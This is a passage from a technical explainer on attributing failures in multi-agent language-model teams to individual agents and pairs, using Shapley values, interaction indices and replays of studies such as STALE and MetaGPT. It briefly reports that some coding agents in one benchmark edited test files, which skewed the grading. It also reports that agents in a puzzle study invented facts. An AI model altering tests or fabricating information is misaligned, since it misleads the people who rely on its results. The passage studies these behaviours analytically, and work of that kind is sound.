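Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, assigns a term to each agent and each pair of agents. It predicts a coalition's failure rate by adding the terms for all the agents and pairs in the coalition to the reference team's rate. It chooses the terms that minimize the weighted squared error of these predictions, while matching the all-reference and all-original teams exactly. With single-agent terms only, the same procedure gives the ordinary Shapley values.

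| Index | P | C | R | P, C | P, R | C, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index with main effects | 0.092 | 0.192 | −0.008 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.317 | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.092 | 0.192 | −0.008 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

Each row sums to 0.80, apart from rounding. Faith-Shap agrees with the Shapley interaction index here because the team has only three agents. In a team of four, the second difference with both other agents replaced has a weight of 1/2 in Shapley-Taylor, 1/3 in the Shapley interaction index and 0.3 in Faith-Shap.

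That heavy weight on the reference team is the main weakness of Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues illustrate it with 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds one unit of output, and every pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. One would expect single terms near 1 and pair terms near −0.1, and Faith-Shap comes close with 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person zero because nobody can do the task alone, so it has to give every pair a positive score. The Shapley interaction index gives the pairs zero. The same weakness makes Shapley-Taylor sensitive to the sign convention. If the developers score the failure avoided, its single terms become 0.50, 0.65 and 0.20 and its pair terms become −0.333, −0.083 and −0.133, so the sizes change as well as the signs.

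Developers who want to know how one agent's share depends on another can use the Shapley interaction index. Shapley-Taylor is easier to explain when the reference team is a natural starting point, because each single term is an effect that somebody has measured. Faith-Shap suits predictions about coalitions. From the three Shapley values alone, one would predict a failure rate of 0.483 for the coalition {P, R}, while the measured rate is 0.25. With Faith-Shap's terms the prediction is 0.258, and all eight predictions are within 0.01 of the measured rates. (These indices are easy to confuse. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) defines all three side by side, along with a further variant under the name n-Shapley values, so a bare "Shapley interaction" in a report is ambiguous.)

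However, pair terms do not always improve predictions on real data. Liu fitted two formulas to the scores of the 32 combinations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. One formula had a term for each component, and the other added a term for each of the ten pairs. The pair terms improved the fit slightly, from 0.916 to 0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score from the rest, the formula with pair terms reached only 0.748, compared with 0.872 for the simpler one. With 16 terms and 32 data points, the larger formula was partly fitting noise, so computed pair scores do not necessarily reflect real structure. Tool use also dominated that experiment, so the simpler formula was likely to do well. Combinations that included tool use averaged 0.204, and the others averaged 0.043.

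### What pair scores miss

Suppose a three-agent team fails exactly when at least k of its agents are originals, where k is one, two or three. By symmetry, every agent's Shapley value is 1/3 for each k.

| Originals needed for failure | Shapley value of each agent | Shapley interaction index of each pair | Dividend of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.333 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Two | 0.333 | 0 | −2 |
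| Three | 0.333 | +0.5 | +1 |

The pair scores distinguish the cases that the Shapley values cannot. But when any two originals in a team of three are enough to cause the failure, every pair scores zero, even though no agent can cause the failure without a partner. If the third agent is a reference, the failure requires both agents in the pair to be originals, and the second difference is +1. If the third agent is an original, either of the two is enough, and the second difference is −1, so the average is zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example against the Shapley interaction index, since their own index gives each pair 1/3 and each single agent zero. Fujimoto and colleagues would reply that a zero index rules out interaction only on average. The separate second differences are therefore worth checking before concluding that a pair is harmless.

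Adding the three-way term restores the lost information, but the term is hard to interpret. It is +1 both for a team in which any single original agent causes failure and for one in which all three are needed for failure. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) describes a similar problem: the existing interaction index alternates between positive and negative as the number of agents needed for an effect grows, although one would expect a high score for a group that is effective only as a whole and a low score for one whose members are each effective alone. The paper proposes a replacement index for groups of any size.

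The number of larger groups also grows quickly with team size. A team of six has 15 pairs and 42 groups of three or more, each with its own dividend. Even in Liu's experiment, which covered every combination of five components, the largest reported three-way term was uncertain, at +0.175 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.352) for a trio that included tool use. Liu calls it exploratory and wants more runs to confirm it.

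### Why do two agents fail together?

From the index of 0.325 for P and C, the developers can infer that the original planner and coder are a bad combination, at least compared with these references, but not why. The planner's messages may be at fault, because the plan leaves out the two currencies and the coder follows plans literally. The interface may be at fault, if P mentions the currencies in a note that the software drops before passing the plan to C. Or both agents may assume that a bank file has one currency, perhaps because they run on the same language model, so that neither corrects the other.

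Any of these explanations could produce the same eight failure rates, because replacing an agent changes several things at once. A reference coder may ask about missing details, read notes that the original coder never receives, and run on a model that behaves differently. But each explanation calls for a different repair. The developers might need to rewrite the planner's instructions, fix the software between the agents, or move one agent to another model.

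A nonzero pair score does not show that two agents communicate. R reads the program and never sees the plan, yet P and R have an index of 0.075 because their effects interact through the code that C writes. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raise a related problem: the same subset of agents can have different effects if the agents act in another order, if messages take another route or if later agents use the content differently. A coalition lists only which agents are on the team, so it does not record these differences.

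Liu defines interference between components as a drop in performance when one joins the others, without committing to a cause. Extra components make the prompt longer, so Liu tested whether length caused the drop by using a control with prompts of matched length, and concluded that it did not explain the effect.

The software team's developers can do something similar by keeping both original agents and changing one thing that passes between them. They could add a line about the two currencies to P's plan and let the run continue. If C then handles the file correctly, the missing information was enough to cause the failure. If C ignores the line, they could check whether C received it, and then whether C still ignores it when running on a different model. The developers can use the pair score to see that they should start with the planner and the coder.

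## How often do agent teams fail through combinations, and do these methods find them?

In the invented software team, pair terms account for almost two thirds of the added failure. Nobody seems to have measured that fraction for language-model teams doing ordinary work. In most of the relevant experiments, researchers planted the faults themselves, and so decided how often combinations would occur. Those experiments can show whether a method finds combinations, but not how often combinations cause failures in ordinary use.

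### Two patches that work separately

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a combined failure in which neither agent makes an obvious mistake. A service reads and writes prices in a database. One coding agent, A, adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price so that the service doesn't have to query the database again. A also changes the update function to delete the copy when a price changes. Meanwhile another agent, B, which cannot see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. The patches merge without a conflict. But if a user looks up a price of 100 and B's function then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100, because B's function doesn't delete the cached copy.

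Suppose the failure score is 1 if the service returns an outdated price, and each agent's reference is an agent that leaves the code alone. The score is 1 with both patches and 0 with only one patch or neither. This is a pure pair effect, so both main effects are zero, the interaction index is +1 and each agent has a Shapley value of 0.5. The developers could fix the failure by changing either patch, or could have prevented it by telling B about the cache.

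### Looking for such pairs in real software

To count failures of this kind, Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE. They started with 685 changes accepted into Django, a widely used web framework, and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. They kept the 417 pairs whose human-written patches merged cleanly and whose tests worked from a shared starting version. A GPT-5-class model then wrote a patch for each task without seeing the other one. The researchers tested each patch alone and then tested the same two patches merged, so chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison. They found interference in 1 of 834 runs, where a single test failed.

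The first grading procedure had found more of these failures, but nearly all of them disappeared after two problems were corrected. Some agents had edited the test files, and the procedure had run each single patch only on its own task's tests but the merged patches on both tasks' tests. If B's patch alone broke one of A's tests, the failure showed up only after the merge. In effect, the procedure recorded v(B) as 0 instead of 1, which turned a second difference of 0 into +1. An interaction score is meaningful only if all four of its failure rates use the same tests.

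The corrected rule may be too strict, however. As published, it ignores any test that fails with either patch alone. A test of a feature that A adds will always fail when only B's patch is present, because the feature does not exist yet. The rule would therefore miss a case in which A's feature works until B's patch joins it:

| Patches applied | Outdated price | B breaks an old function | B disables A's new feature |
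|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second difference | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The second difference separates the last two columns because it includes the result with neither patch. Taken literally, the published rule excludes both. It would even exclude a test of the price example that calls B's new function, since that test fails with A's patch alone. Yet the paper counts failures of newly written functions in its constructed tasks, so the grading code may not follow the definition exactly. It is hard to know how much the rule lowers the count of 1 in 834. The human-written patches give some independent support for a low rate, because the pairs the researchers examined passed their tests after merging.

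Even a reliable count near zero would not show that agents working in parallel rarely interfere with each other. All the tasks came from changes that people had reviewed and accepted, so any incompatibilities had probably been found already. The researchers had also discarded pairs with textual conflicts, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one batch. Xia and colleagues conclude that accepted changes are a poor place to look for unresolved conflicts.

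They therefore constructed tasks from 12 existing Django functions. A script renamed a function, added a required argument or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the function, so only one of the two patches came from an agent. In one task, the script renamed a function that converts the letters in a phone number to digits, and the agent's code called the old name. Interference appeared in 105 of 108 runs, which is unsurprising because the script always made a breaking change and the task required the agent to use the function.

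When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. When the script had added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the function itself despite the message, which created a textual conflict. The message was an accurate and complete description of a finished change. Agents that are still working can often share only a plan or an unfinished patch, and the experiment did not test such messages.

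*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs, none with planted errors, into overlapping categories and concludes that failures are rarely just local mistakes. In 78.6% of the runs, the agents both made a poor joint decision and failed to recover from an error. But these labels come from traces rather than replays, so they don't show that both problems were necessary for the failure. The two categories also overlap almost by definition, since a team that agrees on a wrong answer has usually failed to correct it.

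### Finding planted combinations

Planted faults let researchers check a method's answer. Shah tested his replay method for a single agent's steps on simulated runs with known causes, and Sharma did the same for faulty messages in the simulated payment system described earlier. The policies Sharma studied follow fixed rules and use no language model, so replaying a run with one message restored gives an exact answer.

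Sharma took cases that a policy handled without loss, added faults and checked that a loss appeared. The episodes also contained harmless faults as decoys. In an earlier version without decoys, a rule that simply blamed the earliest faulty message was right every time. The final set had 545 episodes:

| Planted cause | Episodes | Correct with one repair at a time | Correct with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
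| One faulty message | 169 | 100% | 100% |
| Conjunctive: two faults needed | 126 | 100% | 100% |
| Overdetermined: either fault enough | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| The agent's own decisions | 180 | 100% | 100% |

As expected, making one repair at a time fails on the overdetermined cases. Repairing the messages this method identified recovered 82.4% of the loss caused by message faults.

Sharma also estimated how often such interactions occur. In 27.8% of episodes with a loss from message faults (95% confidence interval 23.3 to 32.3%), the effects of repairs made one at a time did not add up to the total effect. In 5.6%, each repair scored zero on its own. These estimates cover 320 episodes, apparently ones in which the simulator generated the faults and none were planted. Sharma acknowledges that the estimates reflect the simulator's settings, not the failure rates of real payment systems.

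In the $28 episode from earlier, the payment processor never received the message that a payment had settled, and messages at the bank feed arrived in the wrong order. Repairing either fault would have fixed the episode. These two faults got $14 each, and five other faults got zero. If the operator had needed to repair both, the shares would have been the same, but the interaction index would have been −$28 instead of +$28.

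Sharma instead searches for a minimal sufficient set, the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss. The search starts with single messages and then tries larger sets. It was right in all 545 episodes and needed 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley values. An operator who only wants to end a failure therefore has little reason to compute the Shapley values. But reporting only one smallest set can leave out an alternative repair that might be cheaper, such as repairing the other $14 message.

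Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, avoid that problem by listing every minimal set of repairs. They tested this on a team of four agents that all ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A planner passed an arithmetic task to two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their results. They corrupted the number in one or both solvers' messages, then restored the clean messages and ran the fourth agent again. In eight of the 24 cases, either corrupted message alone could spoil the answer, so both needed repair. Neither repairing one message at a time nor having a language model read the log solved any of these eight. A search that also tried pairs found the correct sets in all 24 cases.

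In 90 simulated cases, Li and colleagues also tried repairing the two messages with the highest Shapley values. This always ended the failure, but it matched the full list of minimal repairs only in the third of cases where both messages needed repair. In the rest, one repair was enough. This is a good reason not to plan repairs from Shapley values alone, but not a reason to avoid replaying coalitions. The researchers had to measure every coalition to calculate exact Shapley values, and the sign of the interaction index would have shown whether a pair needed one repair or two.

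Their own search considers two messages together only if neither feeds into the other, which is a limitation for many teams. It gave no answer in 30 further cases where one message did feed into the other. In the software team, the coder works from the planner's plan, so the search would never test that pair, which has the largest index. The search also needs an accurate map of which messages depend on which. When the researchers hid 10% of the links in the map, the share of simulated cases with a fully correct answer fell from 100% to about 55%.

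### Causes outside the team

All of these methods can assign blame only to things they can change. Sharma compared them with a method that changes only the agent's decisions. That method could not identify a faulty message in any episode, and it attributed to the agent $114,383.40 of losses that message faults had caused. In the $28 episode, its answer was that the agent should have shipped the goods immediately, although the agent had no evidence that the payment had arrived. More data would not have helped, because the method's list of possible causes contained no messages.

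Shapley values have a similar weakness because they divide the total only among the players the developers include. Suppose the software that connects the agents drops the planner's note about the two currencies. The run then fails with the original coder, C, but not with the reference coder, which always asks about currencies. If the developers count the connecting software as a player, with a working version as its reference, C and the software get 0.5 each. If they leave the software out, it stays faulty in every replay and C gets the full 1.

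But agents don't always get the blame for a missing player. If every coder fails without the note, the reference team fails too, so there is no difference in failure rate to divide among the agents. Failures that the missing player causes by itself stay in the reference team's failure rate, and only those it causes jointly with agents enter the agents' shares. If a team of strong reference agents still fails often, the developers should look for a fault outside the team.

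Sharma's own division between agent and infrastructure instead assigns every joint effect to the infrastructure. It first measures the agent's avoidable loss when all messages work, then charges the infrastructure for any loss the faults add. These steps could also be taken in the opposite order. In the $28 episode, the agent lost nothing when the messages worked, so the infrastructure was charged the whole $28. The best policy in the simulator lost nothing to message faults on average. If it would also have avoided this loss, the opposite order would charge the agent the whole $28, and the Shapley value would charge each side $14. The planted episodes can't settle which division is right, because Sharma defined the injected faults as the cause.

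### Pair scores for whole agents

*MAStrike* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security study, computed interaction indices for pairs of whole language-model agents and found that agents with high Shapley values do not necessarily form pairs with high indices. It appears to be the only study to have computed indices for such pairs, and it concerns failures that the researchers deliberately provoked, so comparable indices for ordinary failures do not seem to exist. The five agents in *Det-MASO* are instead neural networks that score stocks, and Weinberg's are simple simulated agents measured against random behaviour.

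Weinberg's pair scores also need care because they have the opposite sign to the second difference. The formula takes the effect of replacing both agents and subtracts their two leave-one-out effects. If either of two agents could earn a reward of 1 alone, the pair would score +1, which Weinberg interprets as cooperation, although one of the agents is redundant. Weinberg interprets negative scores as interference. The three pairs in a navigation task score between 0.28 and 0.34, and a pair of predators in a hunting task scores −0.87. The sizes are uncertain too, because the paper gives leave-one-out effects of 4.87 and 5.33 for two agents in a grid world in one place, and 4.20 and 5.80 for the same agents in another.

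Better evidence about language models comes from *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), although the study was not designed to measure interaction indices. Two models each received a different half of a puzzle and could exchange messages. The study used 32 kinds of puzzle, with 50 runs of each. A single model given the whole puzzle could usually solve it. Working in pairs lowered the weakest models' scores by roughly half.

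They also paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger models. Their scores can be rearranged into a table of coalitions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the original agent in both positions and the stronger model as the reference. The failure score here is one minus the average puzzle score.

| Reference model | No originals | Original in first position | Original in second position | Both originals | Interaction index |
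|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.648 | +0.242 |
| GPT-5 | 0.068 | 0.244 | 0.294 | 0.648 | +0.178 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.198 | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.648 | +0.292 |

All three indices are positive, so two weak agents do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Replacing either one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowers the failure score from 0.648 to about 0.27, and replacing the other as well lowers it by only another 0.14. One strong agent seems to make up for much of the other's weakness.

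Sun and colleagues did not calculate these indices, and they reported their averages without error estimates, so we can't tell how precise the indices are. They also designed the puzzles so that neither agent could succeed without the other's information, which makes pair effects more likely than in a team whose members work on separate tasks. But part of the difficulty came from the conversation itself, in which agents invented facts, failed to ask their partner for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions against these habits closed about 38% of the gap between working in pairs and working alone.

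### Parts of a single agent

Liu's experiment with all 32 combinations of five components is still the best available example of a complete set of coalitions with real language models. But the components are all parts of one agent. They share a prompt and a model, so they may interfere with each other in ways that separate agents do not.

On HotpotQA, a small Llama model averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. The same part could also help or hurt depending on which others were present. In the first repetition, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it by 0.09 when planning and reflection were also present.

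Such reversals are easy to overinterpret. With tools present, the second difference for structured reasoning and reflection was +0.126 in the first repetition, but only +0.045 when calculated from the averages of all ten. The uncertain three-way term mentioned earlier also relies on the first repetition, so it may shrink too.

The interference also faded as the models improved. The best combination beat the full set of five parts by 32% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 19% with the 70-billion-parameter version, though the 19% difference could be due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was under 1%. If pairs of agents follow the same pattern, experiments with GPT-4.1 nano or Qwen2.5-1.5B will overstate the interactions in current teams. But a stronger model won't necessarily help when an agent lacks information that only another agent has. GPT-5.5, which is far more capable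 than either of those models, still called functions that no longer existed because nobody had told it about the change.

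## Which agent should stand in as the reference?

Suppose a team has only a planner, P, and a coder, C. P leaves a constraint out of the plan, C doesn't check the plan against the user's request, and the team fails in 90% of its runs. If P included the constraint, or if C checked for it, the team would fail in only 10%. The developers replay the team with reference agents, and the shares depend on what those references do:

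| Reference planner | Reference coder | v(none) | v(P) | v(C) | P's share | C's share | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the constraint | Checks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Includes the constraint | Does not check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Omits the constraint | Checks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Omits the constraint | Does not check | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

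In the first row, replacing either agent with its reference prevents the failure, so P and C cause it only together and split the 0.8 equally. In the second row, the reference coder trusts the plan just as C does, so replacing C changes nothing, P gets the whole 0.8, and the interaction is zero. P and C behave the same way in all four rows.

The reference is therefore a standard of conduct. If the reference coder checks the plan, checking is part of a coder's job and C falls short. If the reference coder follows the plan as written, the constraint is P's responsibility alone. More replays can't settle which standard is right, so the developers have to decide what they expect of a coder before they start. If they expect too little of both agents, as in the last row, a team that fails nine times out of ten receives no blame.

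There are several kinds of reference to choose from, and each suits a different question:

| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| No agent at all | Does the team need this role? |
| A weaker model | What does the original model add? |
| A stronger model | Would a better model prevent failures? |
| The same agent with an improved prompt | Would these new instructions help? |
| A corrected action | How much did this one action matter? |
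| The best response to the actual team | How much could an ideal colleague have prevented? |

### Removing the agent

Removal is the simplest choice, but a team may be unable to work without one of its roles. Suppose that C, working alone from the user's request, fails half the time. Without C there is no program, so the team always fails. P's share is 0.2 and C's is −0.3. They sum to −0.1, which is the original team's failure rate of 0.9 minus the empty team's 1. C gets credit because a program that usually fails is better than no program. P's positive share is more useful, since developers can learn from it that this planner does more harm than good, but they still don't know whether a better planner would help.

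*Agent That Matters* reports both kinds of result for MetaGPT, a framework whose agents imitate the staff of a software company. On two sets of programming problems, the product manager was nearly a veto player, an agent without which no coalition succeeds. The quality-assurance engineer had a negligible or negative effect. A developer could reasonably try the team without that engineer, though a better engineer might catch more errors.

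The developers also need a score for coalitions that can't run. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a share-trading team with three analysts, three agents that turned the analyses into market outlooks, and a trader. Only 49 of its 128 coalitions could produce a trade, and the researchers gave the rest a score of zero. They scored teams by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a risk-free rate by its variability. A team that loses money has a negative Sharpe ratio, so it scores worse than a team that can't trade. The trader could therefore get a negative share just for letting the team act on the other agents' bad advice. If zero were the worst possible score, the same rule would give the trader credit for making the team run.

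Removing an agent also changes what the remaining agents read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an empty message replaces an agent's real one. Later agents then work from an input they might never receive in normal use. This shifts the score of every message the removed agent could have sent by the same amount, and more replays don't reduce the shift. The shift is an error when measuring what one message was worth, but it should count when deciding whether to keep the agent. Chen and colleagues avoid it by comparing each message with others the same agent might have written, although that comparison can't expose an agent whose messages are all equally bad.

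### Putting another model in the same role

The reference agent can keep the original agent's role, instructions and tools but run on a different model. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CapaBench, swaps models this way in the four modules of a single agent. They chose Llama3-8B as the fixed default because it is small, freely available and moderately successful, which leaves room for other models to do better.

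The gain left to divide among the modules depends on how well the default reference already does on the task. In navigation planning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from the reference's 58.7% to 71.9%, which left 13.2 percentage points to divide. In operating-system tasks, it raised the rate from 1% to 60.8%, which left 59.8 points. A large share can therefore mean that the model under test is good or that the reference is bad.

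To see whether the default affected their conclusions, Yang and colleagues repeated a set of robot-cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in its place. For each module, they counted how many pairs of test models stayed in the same order:

| Module | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 91.67% |
| Action | 86.11% |
| Planning | 72.22% |
| Reflection | 58.33% |

Random rankings would agree on about 50% of pairs, so the change of default preserved little of the reflection ranking. With the first default, all the reflection values on these tasks were between −0.012 and 0.017, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and give an overall agreement of 85.18%, but the average of the four figures is 77.1%. The test also covered only one kind of task. It supports little beyond trusting the order of models on the modules that matter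 most.

A model that is stronger overall can be weaker in a particular role. On ticket-ordering tasks, Llama3-70B succeeded in 1.6% of cases, while the smaller Llama3-8B succeeded in 19.9%. Most of the loss came from the action module, which had a Shapley value of −0.275. On operating-system tasks, Llama3-70B did better, with 45.1% against 1%. Developers who want a stronger reference should test it in the role, on their own tasks, before using it to judge other agents.

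### Removal and replacement compared

Lu and colleagues applied several kinds of reference to the same teams, so their study shows most directly how much the choice matters. They used four benchmarks: PlanCraft (the Minecraft planning tasks), WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents), and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems). They tested the three kinds of team mentioned earlier and a fourth, in which the agents took orders from a coordinator, or orchestrator, and also exchanged findings with each other.

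All the original agents ran on GPT-5.4. In one set of replays, the researchers removed agents. In another, they replaced an agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, and in a third they gave agents improved prompts. In a fourth, a language model only predicted the effect of removal. They scored each agent by how much its replacement changed the team's success rate. A positive score means the original agent adds to the failure rate, so the scores can be read as shares of failure in the sense used here.

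To measure how concentrated the shares were, they used normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the absolute size of agent i's share divided by the sum of all the absolute sizes. H is 0 if one agent has everything and 1 if all n agents have shares of equal size. The results for teams with an orchestrator and no direct contact between the other agents were:

| Benchmark | Removal | Model replacement | Improved prompt |
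|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.811 |
| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 | 0.755 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.629 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.481 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

On every benchmark, removing agents concentrated the blame shares, mainly because these teams depend on the orchestrator. In teams with an orchestrator, removing it had a Shapley value between −0.16 and −0.34, the most negative of any agent. Switching its model between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B had a value between −0.04 and +0.03. The teams therefore needed an orchestrator, but GPT-5.4 was hardly better in that role than GPT-OSS-120B.

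The result of removing an agent can depend heavily on how the team was designed. On LiveCodeBench, only the coder had a tool for writing the program, so the team could not solve anything without the coder. Any agent with sole use of that tool would have looked indispensable. Removing the coder had a value of −0.62 when the agents worked independently and −0.64 when they worked as peers.

The pattern does not hold for every team. Among peers on PlanCraft, the entropy was 0.713 under removal and 0.469 under model replacement, so replacement concentrated the shares more. High entropy also doesn't mean that every agent matters. The typical effect of replacing a model was only 0.012, about half the typical effect of removal, and shares that are all close to zero can look evenly spread by chance.

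Of GPT-OSS-120B's effects, 46% were positive, meaning that the team did better with it in that role, so it was not simply a worse substitute. On 200 separate WorkBench tasks, replacing the one to three highest-scoring agents with it raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, success was 68.25% with one replacement but fell to 57.75% with four.

Lu and colleagues also tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, in teams running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With three agents replaced, Llama-3.1-8B kept success near the original level, while the 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 models did 5 to 6 points worse. The agents' rankings changed with the substitute too, particularly near the bottom. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent, which tests whether the team needs the role.

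### Improving an agent's instructions

A developer who plans to rewrite an agent's prompt can use the rewritten agent as the reference. Xia and colleagues instead used removal in their trading system, which repeatedly calculated Shapley values and had a language model revise the prompt of the agent with the lowest value. The system usually earned more than the same team with fixed prompts. For example, its return on Meta shares in late 2024 was 13.7%, against 4.4% without the revisions. But they did not compare this with revising a randomly chosen agent's prompt, so the gain may have come from revising any prompt rather than from using Shapley values to choose which one.

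Removal may not identify the right prompt to revise. An agent may contribute little because its instructions are bad or because its role hardly affects the result, and better instructions would help only in the first case. An essential agent may also have little room to improve. The LiveCodeBench coder mattered a lot under removal, but giving it a better prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03.

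Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They first ran an automatic prompt optimiser on 100 separate examples per benchmark to produce an improved prompt for every agent. They then let each method choose one agent to receive its new prompt, and averaged the results over benchmarks and team types:

| How they chose the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Shapley values from removal | 44.2% |
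| Leave-one-out with improved prompts | 48.0% |
| Shapley values with improved prompts | 49.1% |

Matching the reference to the planned change gave an advantage of 4 to 5 percentage points. The advantage was largest on WorkBench, where the first choice raised success by 11 points with matched leave-one-out scores and by 4 with removal. It was smaller and less consistent on BrowseComp-Plus.

However, a developer can use the matched method only after the prompts have been improved. It helps in deciding which of the finished prompts to adopt, which is useful because on PlanCraft improving three agents gave 2.7 points more success than improving all of them. It doesn't help in deciding whose prompt to work on first, though removal can at least offer a guess. The optimiser had also revised all the prompts together, so some of them may have suited a team whose other agents had changed too.

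### Correcting one action

A reference can also replace a single action instead of a whole agent. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in simulations of an economy, a stock market and a social network. Experts chose a safe action for each setting, which was to work and consume at a fixed rate of 0.8 in the economy, hold shares in the market, and do nothing in the social network. The researchers then measured how much riskier the actual run was than one in which every action was safe, and divided that extra risk among the actions the agents had taken.

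As a check, they replaced the highest-scoring actions. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten reduced the final risk by 45%, while replacing ten at random reduced it by 8%. But with Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three increased the risk by 32%. A safe action is evidently not safe in every situation, and several replacements together can have a different effect than their average separate effects suggest. The standard is also strict, since even ordinary buying and selling can count as a source of risk when compared with a market in which everyone holds.

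The more serious limitation for agent teams is that Tang and colleagues replayed the remaining actions as recorded. Suppose the developers did this with a failed run of P and C. Correcting the plan would change nothing, because C's recorded program would stay the same, but correcting the program would fix the run. C would get all the blame and P none, even if C would have written a correct program from a better plan. The split would be different if C wrote a new program from the corrected plan. A report on corrected actions should therefore state whether the other agents could respond.

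### The best possible colleague

The most demanding reference does whatever would have helped the actual team most. Theories of blame, such as the work of Triantafyllou and colleagues described earlier, use this kind of reference. In the two-agent team, the best replacement for C would check P's plan because it needs checking. If P's plan had a different fault, the best replacement would look for that fault instead.

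Such a reference can benefit from hindsight. Sharma scores a single decision in the simulated payment system by how much loss the best alternative would have avoided. The $28 episode therefore looked like the agent's mistake when only the agent's decisions could change. But an agent that always shipped without evidence of payment would send goods to people who never paid, so such a score can penalize a sensible decision.

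These scores also can't be compared directly with Shapley values. Sharma found that one decision could receive the entire loss as its score while two faulty messages split the same loss, so the decision ranked first. An early version of the method got every overdetermined episode wrong for this reason.

When Sharma judges an agent's whole policy, the reference is instead the best policy that uses no hidden information. This standard is fairer because it does not require the agent to guess correctly every time. The reference policy is best overall, but the agent under study did better in 6.9% of episodes, by as much as $1,442.60. For language models, however, nobody can calculate the best policy, so developers can only use the best agent they have found.

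### References that fit badly or do too much

Even a good agent makes a bad reference if the other agents can't read its messages. Suppose the original planner and coder exchange plans in one format and the reference agents use another. The original team fails at a rate of 0.2 and the reference team at 0.1, but any mixed team fails at 0.9 because of the format mismatch. This makes the scores misleading. The original planner and coder each get a share of 0.05, which looks harmless. Their interaction index is −1.5, which looks like two faults with extreme overlap. Leave-one-out gives each of them −0.7, as if both were excellent.

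Real teams have many such requirements. The orchestrator in Lu and colleagues' WorkBench teams had to address the other agents by labels such as "agent_1", and the software rejected names such as "analyst". In Yang and colleagues' shopping tasks, a click had to match the button's name exactly, including capitalization. Software can also hide a mismatch. When an orchestrator wrote an invalid plan, Lu and colleagues' system substituted a generic one, so a reference agent that never produced a valid plan might still have seemed adequate.

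Developers can check for this problem in the results they already have. If mixed teams fail more often than both the all-original team and the all-reference team, developers should read the messages in those replays before interpreting any score. They can then add a small program that converts one format to the other. They should keep it in place for every coalition, because otherwise it becomes another difference between the teams.

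A reference can also do more than its own job. Suppose the planner always omits the constraint, none of its colleagues checks for it, and the failure adds 0.8 to the failure rate. If the reference colleagues don't check either, P's share is 0.8. If every reference colleague does check, the team fails only when all the agents are originals, so they split the 0.8 equally:

| Agents in the team | P's share if no reference colleague checks | P's share if every reference colleague checks |
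|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The planner's mistake is the same throughout, but its share of the blame shrinks with each additional agent that could have caught it. Very capable references therefore tend to make one agent's fault show up as an interaction. This may partly explain the positive indices in the puzzle experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, where the references were much stronger models.

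That result is right if the team's design makes every agent responsible for checking the plan. If only the reviewer has that duty, the reference coder should write good programs from the plans it receives and leave the checking to the reviewer. The developers can include this in the reference agents' instructions, although a strong model may detect the missing constraint anyway.

### The same agents under another score

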